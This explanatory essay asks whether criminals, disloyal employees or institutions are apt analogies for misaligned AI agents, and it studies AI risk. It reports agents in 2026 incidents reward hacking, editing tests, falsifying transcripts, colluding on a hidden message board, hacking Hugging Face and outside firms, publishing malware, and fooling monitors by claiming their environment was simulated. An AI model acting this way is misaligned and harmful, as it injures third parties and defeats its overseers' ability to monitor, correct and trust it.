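# Are dangerous people and institutions a good analogy for misaligned AI?

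## What is being compared, and when does an analogy count as evidence?

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks over many steps, for example by running commands, editing files and sending emails. As companies give agents more work, researchers, journalists and lawmakers have tried to explain what a badly behaved one might do. Many compare it to a person, such as a criminal or an employee who turns against the firm. Others compare AI to an institution, such as a corporation or a hostile state. People use these comparisons both to alarm and to reassure, sometimes using the same one for both, so readers need a way to tell when an analogy is evidence of how dangerous agents are.

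### Misaligned agents

A *misaligned agent* is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to repair a program until it passes a set of tests, and the agent edits the tests so that the broken program passes. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has observed this kind of behaviour in programming and research tasks. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how the newest models it tested raised their scores by modifying the tests or the scoring code, or by getting hold of the answer METR used to check their work.

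The behaviour comes from training. Developers train a model by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, to make outputs with a high score, or reward, more likely. The reward is meant to track what the developers want, but an output can score well without being what they want. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes a harmless case from OpenAI. A scoring system happened to give higher marks to outputs that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, so the models learned to mention them. OpenAI then used those outputs to train further models, and several ended up fixated on creatures that nobody had asked for.

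*Reward hacking* means earning a high training or test score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Its frequency depends heavily on the setting. METR found it in 0.7% of runs by OpenAI's 2025 model o3 across one collection of tasks, and in every run on one task from another collection. This may be because the model could see the whole scoring function in the second collection. Asking a model to use only the methods the task's designer likely intended doesn't reliably help. In one set of trials that MIRI tabulates, the rate was 80% with the original prompt and 95% with a prompt that made this request.

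An *instance* is one running copy of a model. Many instances can share the same weights, so a disposition that training produced in one is present in all of them.

Misalignment does not require malice. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a spectrum of misalignment that includes exploiting a loophole or concealing information and has a durable objective incompatible with human safety at its far end. According to CSIS, studies have shown models taking harmful actions but have not demonstrated that deployed frontier models have such an objective.

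### The human comparisons in use

In these comparisons, the familiar thing is the *source case* and the misaligned agent is the *target case*. Most of the comparisons draw on six source cases, each of which supports both a pessimistic conclusion and a reassuring one.

| Source case | The alarming conclusion | The reassuring conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal | It will break rules whenever that pays | Police, courts and punishment keep most crime within bounds |
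| Disloyal employee | It has access that no outsider has | Firms catch insiders through audits and colleagues |
| Careless person | It can do great damage without meaning any | Better instructions and supervision fix the problem |
| Sociopath | Good manners can hide the absence of a conscience | People without much conscience still mostly obey rules that serve them |
| Corporation | A large organisation can pursue ends that few of its members would choose | Society already lives with agents more capable than any one person |
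| State | Some agents are too strong for anyone to punish | Even strong states usually find trade cheaper than war |

Both columns sound sensible, which ought to bother anyone who finds one of them convincing.

### The form of the argument

The reasoning behind nearly every cell of that table runs:

1. B has property C.
2. A resembles B.
3. So A has C.

Here B is the source case and A the target case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives essentially this form and notes that the conclusion never follows with certainty. Some analogies don't support their conclusion at all. Judging such arguments by counting similarities can mislead, as an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein shows. The relation "has the same colour as" among swans has the same logical properties as the relation "is congruent with" among line segments. Each holds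 between a thing and itself, runs in both directions, and passes along a chain from one item to the next. But the fact that swans of the same colour gather in groups is no reason to conclude that congruent line segments do.

Appearances can also mislead. The psychologists Gentner and Smith (2012) point out that a dishwasher may look like a clothes dryer but works quite differently inside. An electric circuit looks nothing like a plumbing system, yet comparing the two is useful. Gentner's definition in *Analogy* (2025) requires the system of relations among the parts to match, whether or not the parts resemble each other.

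The philosopher of science Mary Hesse made the requirement stricter. She held that the property being inferred must be causally connected to the likenesses on which the argument rests, and that the target must not lack anything essential to that connection. Physicists once had great success treating heat as a flowing fluid. When they discovered that heat is not conserved, the analogy became unacceptable by Hesse's standard, because conservation was central to the theory of fluid flow. Paul Bartha later expressed much the same idea by asking what connects the known likenesses to C in the source case, and whether there is any known reason why that connection should fail in the target. So step 2 has to cover whatever causes C, and resemblance in other respects doesn't strengthen the argument.

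An added similarity can even weaken an argument from analogy. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which gives some reason to think that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars today is freezing, so it resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. But cold makes life less likely, so this added similarity makes the argument for life on Mars today weaker than the argument for life back then.

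Hesse's rule is probably a little too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, and guessed that lightning would share a thirteenth, attraction to metal points. He knew of no cause that linked the twelve to the thirteenth, but his guess was still reasonable, and he called for an experiment to test it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who say an analogy makes a claim plausible can mean either that it raises the claim's probability or only that the claim now deserves investigation. Comparisons between AI and people very often show only that a claim deserves investigation, but are then quoted as though they had raised its probability.

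### A worked example: catching the rogue employee

Take the reassuring argument that companies usually catch rogue employees, so they will catch rogue AI agents as well.

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body, publishes what it believes to be the largest study of fraud by employees. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases in 143 countries and territories, which examiners investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Because every case was detected, the data can't be used to estimate what share of fraudsters escape, so the word "usually" in step 1 is a guess. ACFE itself concedes that the true extent of fraud may never be fully measurable.

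The figures are much better at showing how firms catch the people they do catch. Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds, internal audit 15%, and management review 13%. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, and customers and vendors almost a third. Firms therefore catch fraud most often because other people notice something and have a reason to report it. For that to carry over to an AI agent, somebody has to see the agent's work, understand it well enough to find it odd, and have no stake in staying silent. A human colleague might meet these conditions. Another instance of the same model shares its weights with the one that misbehaved, and we won't know whether it would report anything until someone tests it.

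Audits depend on a different condition, that the wrongdoer doesn't control all the records. Fraudsters do try to control them, and only 11% of the cases involved no concealment. An AI agent could have less control over the records than the clerk, or more. A company can log every command an agent runs, which it could hardly do with a person. But the models METR observed targeted the tests and scoring code that METR meant to check them with. An agent with wide access to a company's systems closely resembles a trusted insider, and that likeness makes detection harder, which is a case of the Antarctic problem.

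Detection also takes time. The typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone found it and cost about $9,400 a month. Surveillance and monitoring found frauds after a median of six months, compared with 24 months for those that came to light through the police. A year's delay is tolerable when one person steals at a human pace, but it would not be with an AI agent that could do its damage in an afternoon.

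Most of the fraudsters (84%) had shown at least one behavioural warning sign. Some such signs, like sudden spending or money trouble at home, come from a private life, which an AI agent doesn't have. An AI agent may show other signs, but people would have to learn what they are.

Catching a wrongdoer also has to stop the harm. Employers dismissed 68% of the perpetrators, and dismissal ends a person's access. Shutting down one instance of an AI leaves the others running with the same weights. But the developer can also withdraw or retrain all the instances together, which no employer can do with dishonest staff, so shared weights can make the harm either harder or easier to stop.

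The narrower claim that survives is that companies will catch misbehaving agents when an independent observer sees the work, the agent can't alter the records, and discovery comes before most of the damage. This claim no longer depends much on the comparison with employees, and people can test it directly. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in programming tasks, compares three ways of detecting it: extra tests hidden from the agent, a language model that judges the agent's work, and a check for edits to the test files. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the hidden tests added little. Because this evidence comes from AI agents themselves, it should outweigh the fraud statistics on the question of catching them. However, it covers only cheating on coding tasks, and the judge's strong results are for the cases where cheating is easiest to recognise.

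### Barnett's objection, and the replies

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, made a general case against AI risk analogies in 2024. He collected ten of them from well-known figures, including comparisons with a superior alien species, nuclear weapons, an engineered virus and the sorcerer's apprentice. He complained that both speakers and listeners mistake these analogies for arguments, treating a vivid picture as a model of how AI systems will behave when no credible model supports it.

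Much of Barnett's case concerned how people choose analogies. Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from AI, had compared training an AI to raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when small but could tear off its keeper's face as an adult. Barnett asked why she had chosen a chimpanzee when a golden retriever would have been equally valid. He granted that the chimpanzee shows misalignment is *possible*, but said it gives no reason to think misalignment is likely. He said the same of the popular comparison with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes and produced creatures who mostly care about other things. One could equally compare AI training with what a single person learns in a lifetime, and that comparison suggests a different answer.

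Barnett thought analogies were fine for explaining an idea or conveying a picture. He also accepted them as members of a reference class, a set of comparable cases used to estimate a base rate, as long as whoever builds the class looks for all the relevant cases and doesn't keep only the frightening ones.

Several people objected, and one reply was that we shouldn't judge an analogy without considering its purpose. Physics textbooks compare electromagnetic fields with shaking strings, and the fact that fields aren't made of string is no objection. On this view, we can't say whether AI is more like an alien or a dog until we know what the comparison is for. This seems right, and it fits with Hesse's and Bartha's view that a difference matters only if it affects the cause of the property in question.

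Another suggestion was that whoever offers an analogy should also give a plausible rival and explain where AI falls between the two. This works fairly well for the chimpanzee example. A further proposal was to rank analogies below both explicit models and reference classes as evidence. The difference between an analogy and a reference class is then a matter of degree, since a reference class is better the fewer people dispute it. The fraud cases are a decent reference class for next year's embezzlers, but an analogy when applied to AI agents.

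Barnett's alternative also drew a complaint. He wanted detailed arguments about real systems, but the systems that worried people did not exist yet, and his "straightforward extrapolation" from 2024 trends relied on unstated assumptions about which trends would last. The complaint was fair at the time, but it has weakened somewhat as researchers have gathered evidence on what actual agents do.

A critic argued that familiar comparisons are riskier than strange ones, because calling AI an alien more or less admits ignorance, while a familiar comparison invites detailed predictions that may be wrong. Barnett answered that "alien" carries assumptions too, since it suggests a Hollywood creature with no shared history and a fixed hostile goal. Whoever is right about aliens, the critic's warning applies to comparisons with criminals and employees. Language models learn from human writing and reply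 in fluent sentences, so people easily compare them to humans and tend to assume they have a whole human psychology.

### What a comparison does to policy

The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* surveys 55 analogies for AI and the policy concerns each one highlights. Calling AI a tool draws attention to reliability and engineering, while calling it an agent draws attention to incentives and the old problem of getting a delegate to serve the person who appointed it.

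In law, the choice of analogy can decide a case. International lawyers have compared autonomous weapons to ordinary weapons, combatants, child soldiers and animals used in war, and each comparison has different consequences for whether the weapons are legal. A US court that treats a chatbot like a search engine might give its maker some of the protection that online services have for content that others create. If the court instead treats the chatbot as creating its own content, the company could be liable for that content.

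It is less clear how strongly a metaphor influences people. The Institute for Law & AI cites a 2011 experiment in which some participants read about crime as a "beast" and others as a "virus". Most people in both groups favoured law and order, but the majority was smaller in the "virus" group, which put more weight on measures like those of public health. The effect was modest, and the legal examples mostly show what an analogy *could* change.

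Criminals, sociopaths and disloyal employees don't have their own entries among the 55, but at least one of these analogies has already been used to support a policy. beSpacific's *Agentic Misalignment* reproduces the highlights of a study in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, put 16 models from several companies into invented corporate settings. In at least some cases, models from every developer turned to malicious insider behaviour when that was the only way to avoid being replaced or to achieve their goal. Anthropic presented the results under the heading of "insider threats". DLA Piper's *Agentic misalignment* (2025), a law firm's briefing for business readers, adopted the phrase and accordingly recommended guardrails to constrain, monitor and oversee AI. That may well be good advice, but the natural advice would have been clearer instructions if everyone had described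 the behaviour as carelessness, or penalties if they had described it as crime. Spending money on the wrong remedy would improve safety very little.

### Four tests

Four kinds of causes have to carry over from people and institutions to AI agents, and a comparison can hold for one kind but not another.

- Motive: what leads the criminal, the careless worker or the corporation to do harm, and does anything of the same kind operate in the AI agent?
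- Restraint: what holds the source case back, whether conscience, fear of punishment or the need for other people's help, and would it hold back the agent?
- Scale: how much harm can one person or institution do before somebody steps in, and do the limits of time, skill and money that keep the figure down apply to software?
- Group behaviour: when many such agents work together, do they check one another or join in? People do both. Colleagues supplied most of the tips in the fraud cases, but where three or more people colluded, the median loss was $324,000, against $55,000 for a fraudster who worked alone.

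## What did AI agents do when they crossed limits in 2026?

To apply these four tests, we need to know what AI agents have done. Much of the earlier evidence came from invented settings where no outsider could get hurt, such as the fictional companies in Anthropic's study of insider threats. Then, within two weeks in the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, each disclosed that agents being tested had acted against real organisations or people who had no part in the testing.

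### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In early July OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into software through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret string, the "flag", as proof. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be broken into that way.

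Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what followed. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, and a copy of the messages the agents had sent one another.

OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, without messaging the others. But the agents all installed software from the same internal store, and some noticed they could leave text there for others to find. On July 8 one agent started what became the main message board. More than 50 others joined within a few hours, and by July 13 about 1,200 agents had posted over 70,000 messages and files.

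Most of this traffic concerned cheating. The agents quickly worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything, but they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained them, so they looked for a way to fool it. OpenAI's setup had no such check, so they could have just submitted the calculated flags. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Others persuaded agents with little budget left to run experiments that might ruin those agents' own tasks but would inform the rest. Some learned to falsify their transcripts, so that a transcript showed one command while a different one ran. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain such falsifications, though all the ones investigators found were small trials.

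This work led the agents to attack Hugging Face in search of clues about the scorer. On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. Early the next day the same agent found a way to get private data from the company's servers, and hundreds of agents stopped their other work to help. By the afternoon one of them was running its own code on the servers, and the agents began spreading through the company's systems.

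About 700 agents took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that were active during it and had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, over 90% quickly joined in. About 95% of the agents involved were instances of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a study of the year's incidents by two Georgetown University researchers, draws on OpenAI's and Hugging Face's own reports for the extent of the damage. The agents gained administrator-level access to several clusters of machines and ran code on dozens of servers. Separately, GPT-5.6 Sol agents copied private evaluation data into a public dataset.

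Some agents refused to join the attack. One, whose reasoning OpenAI published, noted that others on the board were breaking into Hugging Face's servers and called this "clearly unethical", adding "We won't". It is hard to say how common refusal was. More than nine-tenths of the 533 agents joined quickly, and the rest did not necessarily object to the attack. Many that joined had also written that the attack fell outside their task, so recognising the problem did not reliably keep agents out.

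### Agents that acted alone

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own test records. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases, and in September Anthropic added a fourth, which had happened in January. All four took place in exercises built by the same outside firm, in which a model had to retrieve a flag from a fictional target. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The instructions also didn't say which systems were off limits.

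| Model | What it did | Known effect | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library that supplies most Python software | 15 systems ran the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security firm's database | PyPI's automatic checks removed the package, which had been available for about an hour |
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target | The runs reached several hundred rows of live data, and at least one deleted a user's account | In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
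| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | The model gained access to accounts unrelated to the exercise | The model stopped when it concluded that the company was real |
| Opus 4.6 (early version) | Broke into an outsider's machine and changed its settings | The model read one person's personal information | The run used up its computing budget |

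Each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and the models could be very persistent. Mythos 5 needed an email address to publish its package, but the first provider it tried required a phone number. It tried several ways to get money for a phone number, including using payment credentials, before it found a free email service that PyPI accepted. Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target, which made its task impossible. It tried to give up eight times, but another configuration mistake prevented it from stopping, so it carried on and broke into someone else's machine.

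In AISI's tests, agents also targeted individual people. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise on simulated networks, using seven models that were deliberately given internet access. Between July 25 and 28, agents in 10 of those runs took 19 actions that AISI had not authorized. In the worst sequence, a Mythos 5 agent tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the maintainers, who approve changes to the software, then used several invented identities to press one of them to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under a new name. It also sent people messages and files meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code.

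One agent left public notes inviting other agents on the same exercise to collaborate and explaining how to reuse the accounts it had created. Later agents found and used these notes. Anthropic reported no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide evidence in its four incidents. But Mythos 5 was the model mainly responsible in AISI's tests and was also involved in Anthropic's incidents, so a lack of concealment in one setting is weak evidence about how the same model will behave in another.

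### Probing during ordinary work

All of these agents had instructions to break into something. Transluce, an independent laboratory, studied records on urlquery.net, a public site that scans web addresses, and found other agents that seemed to have been asked only to fetch data. Lemieux and Abouzeid recount that on three occasions between May 25 and June 21, such agents failed to get data in the normal way and then tested the provider's website for security weaknesses. This makes it harder to explain the incidents as hacking exercises that spilled over.

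The providers were a university's digital library, the statistics site Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. In the Australian case, the probe came minutes after a security service blocked a download. The agent then got the same public file from a server the institute used for testing. None of the attempts to break in worked. Transluce connects two of the three cases to OpenAI's agents based on their shared targets, tactics and timing, and traces the same pattern of escalation back to March 6.

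OpenAI has described a similar case. On May 15, one of its internal models, which had been asked for a county's earnings data, tried disposable email addresses, searched for access keys that people had leaked online, and logged in with one. When it still got no data, it reported nine values and claimed to have read them off a chart. Fortune (2026) reported that the researcher Kenneth DeGraff found agents reusing exposed keys to collect crime statistics from an FBI site, even though the statistics were meant for the public.

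Agents also used places nobody was watching. The programmer Simon Willison compiled a timeline of their activity on a dormant German wiki, where they made about 13,000 edits in one week in June. When they noticed that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they started making backup copies with names beginning "ZZZ". According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), the agents, believed to be OpenAI's, were trading answers to a timed test.

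### The harm, and what stopped it

Investigators have documented little harm compared with the access the agents had. The harm consists mainly of break-ins, stolen credentials, exposed private data, at least one deleted account, and cleanup work. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from the 19 agent actions it examined, although a few had limited effects.

Luck and outsiders did much to limit the harm. In AISI's case, a maintainer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who distrusted it opened it inside an isolated system. AISI's security team noticed unusual network traffic on July 28 and ended every run within an hour, but by then the behaviour had been going on for three days. AISI concedes that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and that this depended on people being vigilant.

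Hugging Face's security software recognized an attack from the early signs but didn't rate the alert as serious enough to call in the staff on duty. The attack faded early on July 12, when a large share of the agents' runs ended at the same time, including those of every central coordinator the investigators had identified. Wijk and colleagues don't know why. Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on July 13. The agents had been conspicuous, with more than 17,000 separate actions and queries according to ThePrint, an Indian news site.

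OpenAI had missed earlier chances to intervene. Its agents had been leaving one another notes since May 12, and one of its teams saw worrying behaviour later that month, but nobody responded adequately. On July 4 the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI rebuilt the software store, which wiped the messages, but four days later the agents had a message board again. The company did not connect its agents to the intrusion until July 20, four days after Hugging Face had announced it. OpenAI now says that its current monitoring, which was not running on these tests, would have alerted it more than a day before the breach.

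Anthropic's internal research model stopped on its own, but when Anthropic replayed that moment many times, the model backed off in only about 5% of the replays. The victims weren't much of a safeguard either, since neither of the two companies that Anthropic had managed to contact by late July had noticed anything.

Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. Its new monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught them reliably. A monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor accepted this. When the model's reasoning was removed from the transcripts, the rate rose to about 50%. An AI judge was good at spotting blatant cheating in the coding benchmark EvilGenie, but a monitor can evidently do worse when it also reads the reasoning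 of the model it is checking.

### How often it happens

Only AISI's report lets us calculate a rate under known conditions. Agents crossed the limits in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%, and most of those 10 runs came from one model.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

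These numbers are less reliable than they look. A single agent took most of the 19 actions in one long effort. Later agents picked up accounts that an earlier one had left behind, so the runs weren't independent. Some of the instructions also wrongly implied that the exercise had no permitted solution, although agents misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

Anthropic rebuilt the situation in simulation to get better numbers. Its researchers gave models a hacking exercise that they could solve only by going out of bounds, and counted the runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, planting malicious software or breaking into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 took such an action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5 was the outlier. The rates for the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 were 21% and 22%, so these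 results don't show models getting steadily better.

The absolute figures may also be unreliable. The program that ran the simulation was trying to draw out bad behaviour, which probably pushed the rates up. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only in runs where they had correctly written that the environment was fake, so we can't tell what they would do in a real system that they took for real.

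How often a model misbehaves depends heavily on the scenario, so a single percentage mostly reflects the test used. When a coding task could not be finished without probing the limits of the test environment, Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. In a simplified copy of the Hugging Face attack, none of the eight ordinary models tested attacked, while a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to reward hack did so in 38% of runs.

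### Gaps in the record

We know about these cases because someone noticed them and chose to publish them. Lemieux and Abouzeid collected 18 incidents that came to light by the end of September, but they warn that such a collection can't show how common the behaviour is. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but Lemieux and Abouzeid read the law's definition as excluding nearly every case here.

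Anthropic's large reviews don't show how often agents cross limits when they have the chance. The company first reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet, whether or not it did. That review missed the fourth incident. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found no further cases as severe. This is some reassurance about Anthropic's own records, but most of those agents may never have had an opportunity to cross a limit.

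OpenAI's known cases are almost certainly an undercount. The company says its misalignment reports shouldn't be used to judge how often misalignment happens, and in two of the reported cases its monitors had covered only 20% of the samples. It expects reviewing its logs to take months and has been notifying dozens of outside organisations. Axios reports that volunteers keep finding more sites that agents have used.

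The most serious cases also come from tests in which the developer or evaluator had switched off the safeguards customers normally get. Anthropic says the filters on its released models would have blocked its first three incidents. The data-fetching cases show that agents can start probing without being given a hacking task, but OpenAI's cases seem to come from training, so they aren't evidence about released products either. Only one of the 18 incidents involved an agent in ordinary use. That agent published a blog post attacking a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project. Its operator was anonymous at the time, so it's unclear how much of this the agent did on its own.

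Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, when it still didn't know whose model was responsible. That timing counts against a publicity stunt by companies keen to show how powerful their models are, which some commentators suspected, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

Developers control most of the evidence, which is a better reason for caution. OpenAI chose the dates that Wijk and colleagues could examine and had the right to redact non-public information, although the investigators say they noted any redaction that mattered to their conclusions. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises with far more material than they could read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, do much of the reading. They caught it making mistakes and judging the agents' actions too charitably, and they say they can't rule out that it misled them on purpose.

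## Were these agents more like criminals or careless people?

Two people can do the same damage and deserve very different treatment, depending on what each intended and knew. Criminal law has categories for these differences, and they make the first of the four tests, motive, more exact. The Model Penal Code, a template that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many US states drew on, sets out four levels of fault. People act with *purpose* when they are trying to cause a result, and with *knowledge* when they are practically certain it will follow. They act with *recklessness* when they are aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and go ahead anyway, and with *negligence* when they fail to notice such a risk but a reasonable person would have noticed it.

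The Code applies these levels separately to each part of an offence. A trespasser can enter a building on purpose, know that he has no permission, and be merely negligent about the fire he starts there. Similarly, an AI agent can aim to get into a server without aiming to hurt its owner.

We can use these levels without calling an agent guilty. Lemieux and Abouzeid call the agents of 2026 "deviant, not criminal", because "crime" implies an intent and culpability that they think AI systems lack. When they write that an agent "believed" something, they mean only that its written reasoning contained the claim. We can likewise read the levels as descriptions of how an agent's behaviour depends on the information in front of it.

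| Level | In a person | Evidence of the same pattern in an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Wants the result, or needs it as a means | It finds new routes to the result when blocked, and loses interest once the result stops being useful |
| Knowledge | Is practically certain of the result | It carries on after unambiguous proof of what will happen |
| Recklessness | Sees the risk and goes ahead | Signs of danger change what it writes about the risk but hardly change what it does |
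| Negligence | Misses a risk that others would see | It never raises the risk during the task, but recognizes the same evidence when shown it separately |

Researchers can test for the patterns in the last column by rerunning the same model from the same point with one fact changed, whereas a court cannot rerun events.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

Hugging Face had to infer the agents' motive from outside. In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the security writer Schneier (2026) quotes the company's conclusion that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat the evaluation by getting the benchmark's reference solutions, which Hugging Face might host. OpenAI gave much the same explanation in its first statement, on July 21. On this view, the agents resemble a student who breaks into the staff room for the answer sheet.

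But the agents already had a way to calculate the answers. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It tagged 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or in records of other attempts. The main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or records for about 30%. These motives overlap, since records of earlier attempts might also show how the scorer worked. The investigators didn't have time to check the tags in detail.

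The agents' mistake about the scorer also appears in OpenAI's later findings. According to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*, the agents tampered with their transcripts because they believed it would help their score. OpenAI's technical report calls the models' actions "unintended" and a byproduct of trying to solve the evaluation. "Unintended" presumably means that OpenAI didn't want these actions, which leaves open what the agents were trying to do.

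These explanations are fairly consistent with each other. The agents were trying to get a passing score, and they broke into Hugging Face looking for a way to fool a check that didn't exist.

Their mistake doesn't reduce the fault much. A burglar who cracks a safe that turns out to be empty has still broken in on purpose. Believing they had permission would be a better excuse, but the agents' instructions allowed them to use only one specified weakness, and one agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." In the sample they checked, Wijk and colleagues found no agent that thought the attack was an intended part of its task. So the nearest human comparison for the break-in itself is someone who enters on purpose, knowing they have no permission.

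The evidence suggests that the agents were less culpable when it came to harming Hugging Face. One agent had a key that could have restarted or deleted the company's machines but decided not to use it that way, citing ethical risks, though it kept using stolen credentials. Another asked on the message board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea when a third agent objected that this would be social engineering. The agent that had handed out hundreds of assignments hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the test targets. It seemed to lose interest when others found no connection, but its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of budget.

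An agent that wanted to hurt Hugging Face would probably have used that key. But the agents didn't show much concern for the company either. A search of all the transcripts found at most six in which an agent considered alerting a human, and no agent alerted one. One agent said it wasn't its task to report exposed credentials.

Courts often treat concealment as a sign that someone knew they were doing wrong. The agents hid a great deal, but mostly from the scorer and from automatic security checks. Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that the agents intended to deceive people. In the clearest case, an agent submitted a malicious change to one of Hugging Face's private code repositories and labelled it "isolated diagnostics".

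### Anthropic's change of view

Anthropic first treated its own incidents as something close to an honest mistake. In July it judged them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software and settings around a model). Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, so they had some reason to think real systems were part of the exercise. But it also said that Mythos 5's efforts to publish its malicious package fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever the model believed.

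In September Anthropic withdrew much of this. It now found two kinds of misalignment: *biased reasoning*, in which a model reads the evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and *recklessness*, in which it keeps pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. It also conceded that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what the models had said about them.

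The change is based largely on experiments with Mythos 5. Anthropic showed each tool result from the incident, without its context, to a fresh instance of the model. These instances judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly labelled them as real in only three cases, about 1%. The model could evidently recognize the signs, which is enough for negligence.

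Other tests point to recklessness. Anthropic replayed the moment when the model was about to commit to its plan and added evidence that the internet was real. The model wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of replays with this evidence, up from about 11% without it, but it acted outside the exercise about 45% of the time either way.

When Anthropic added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never went ahead with the upload by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. This counts against the idea that it wanted to attack real systems. It also means that the model went ahead only when there was some doubt about whether the host was real.

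Lawyers call it wilful blindness when people avoid finding out whether what they suspect is true. Under the Model Penal Code, awareness of a high probability that something is true counts as knowledge, unless the person actually believes it is false. Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation. If it really believed this, it was at most reckless, but if the claim was an excuse, it looks more like the model acted knowingly. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was aware of being dishonest, but had some reason to doubt that it fully believed the claim.

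Opus 4.7 is a simpler case. It recognized that the company was real, but assumed that attacking it was permitted because the company was reachable and had the same name as the fictional one. When Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorized, the model went ahead much less often. This looks like the behaviour of a careless contractor who demolishes the wrong house, but would probably have stopped if the neighbours had objected.

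### What written reasoning can show about motive

Much of the evidence about the agents' motives comes from their *chain of thought*, the text they wrote before acting. But models don't always write down what influences them, and what they write can depend on who they expect to read it. When Anthropic interrupted Mythos 5's run to ask whether its actions might cause real harm, the model acknowledged the possibility in 13% of cases. The figure rose to 27% when the question came with an assurance that the operators wouldn't read the answer.

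The answers also shifted with what the model had already done. Shortly after it committed to uploading the package, it acknowledged a possible real-world effect in as many as 88% of replays. That figure later fell to almost zero and was still that low when the model published the package. When the model admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it backtracked 56% of the time, saying that everything was certainly simulated, and stopped or cut back only 7% of the time. A person who had talked himself into something might give answers like these, but so might a system that simply tends to continue text in the direction it has been going.

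Some evidence suggests that these agents were more like careless people. When Mythos 5 was reminded which systems were in scope, it stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it read, but in only 40% if the reminder came three turns earlier. If the model had deliberately decided to break the rule, the timing of the reminder shouldn't have mattered so much. However, these replays started partway through a harmful run, so the model may partly have been continuing the behavior already in the transcript.

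The Hugging Face agents' reasoning might be somewhat more candid. They worked hard to falsify the record of their actions but showed no sign of falsifying their reasoning, apparently because they didn't expect the scorer to read it. Developers could easily destroy this candor by training models to produce reasoning that looks acceptable. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite experiments in which penalizing what models wrote made their reasoning less useful for monitoring.

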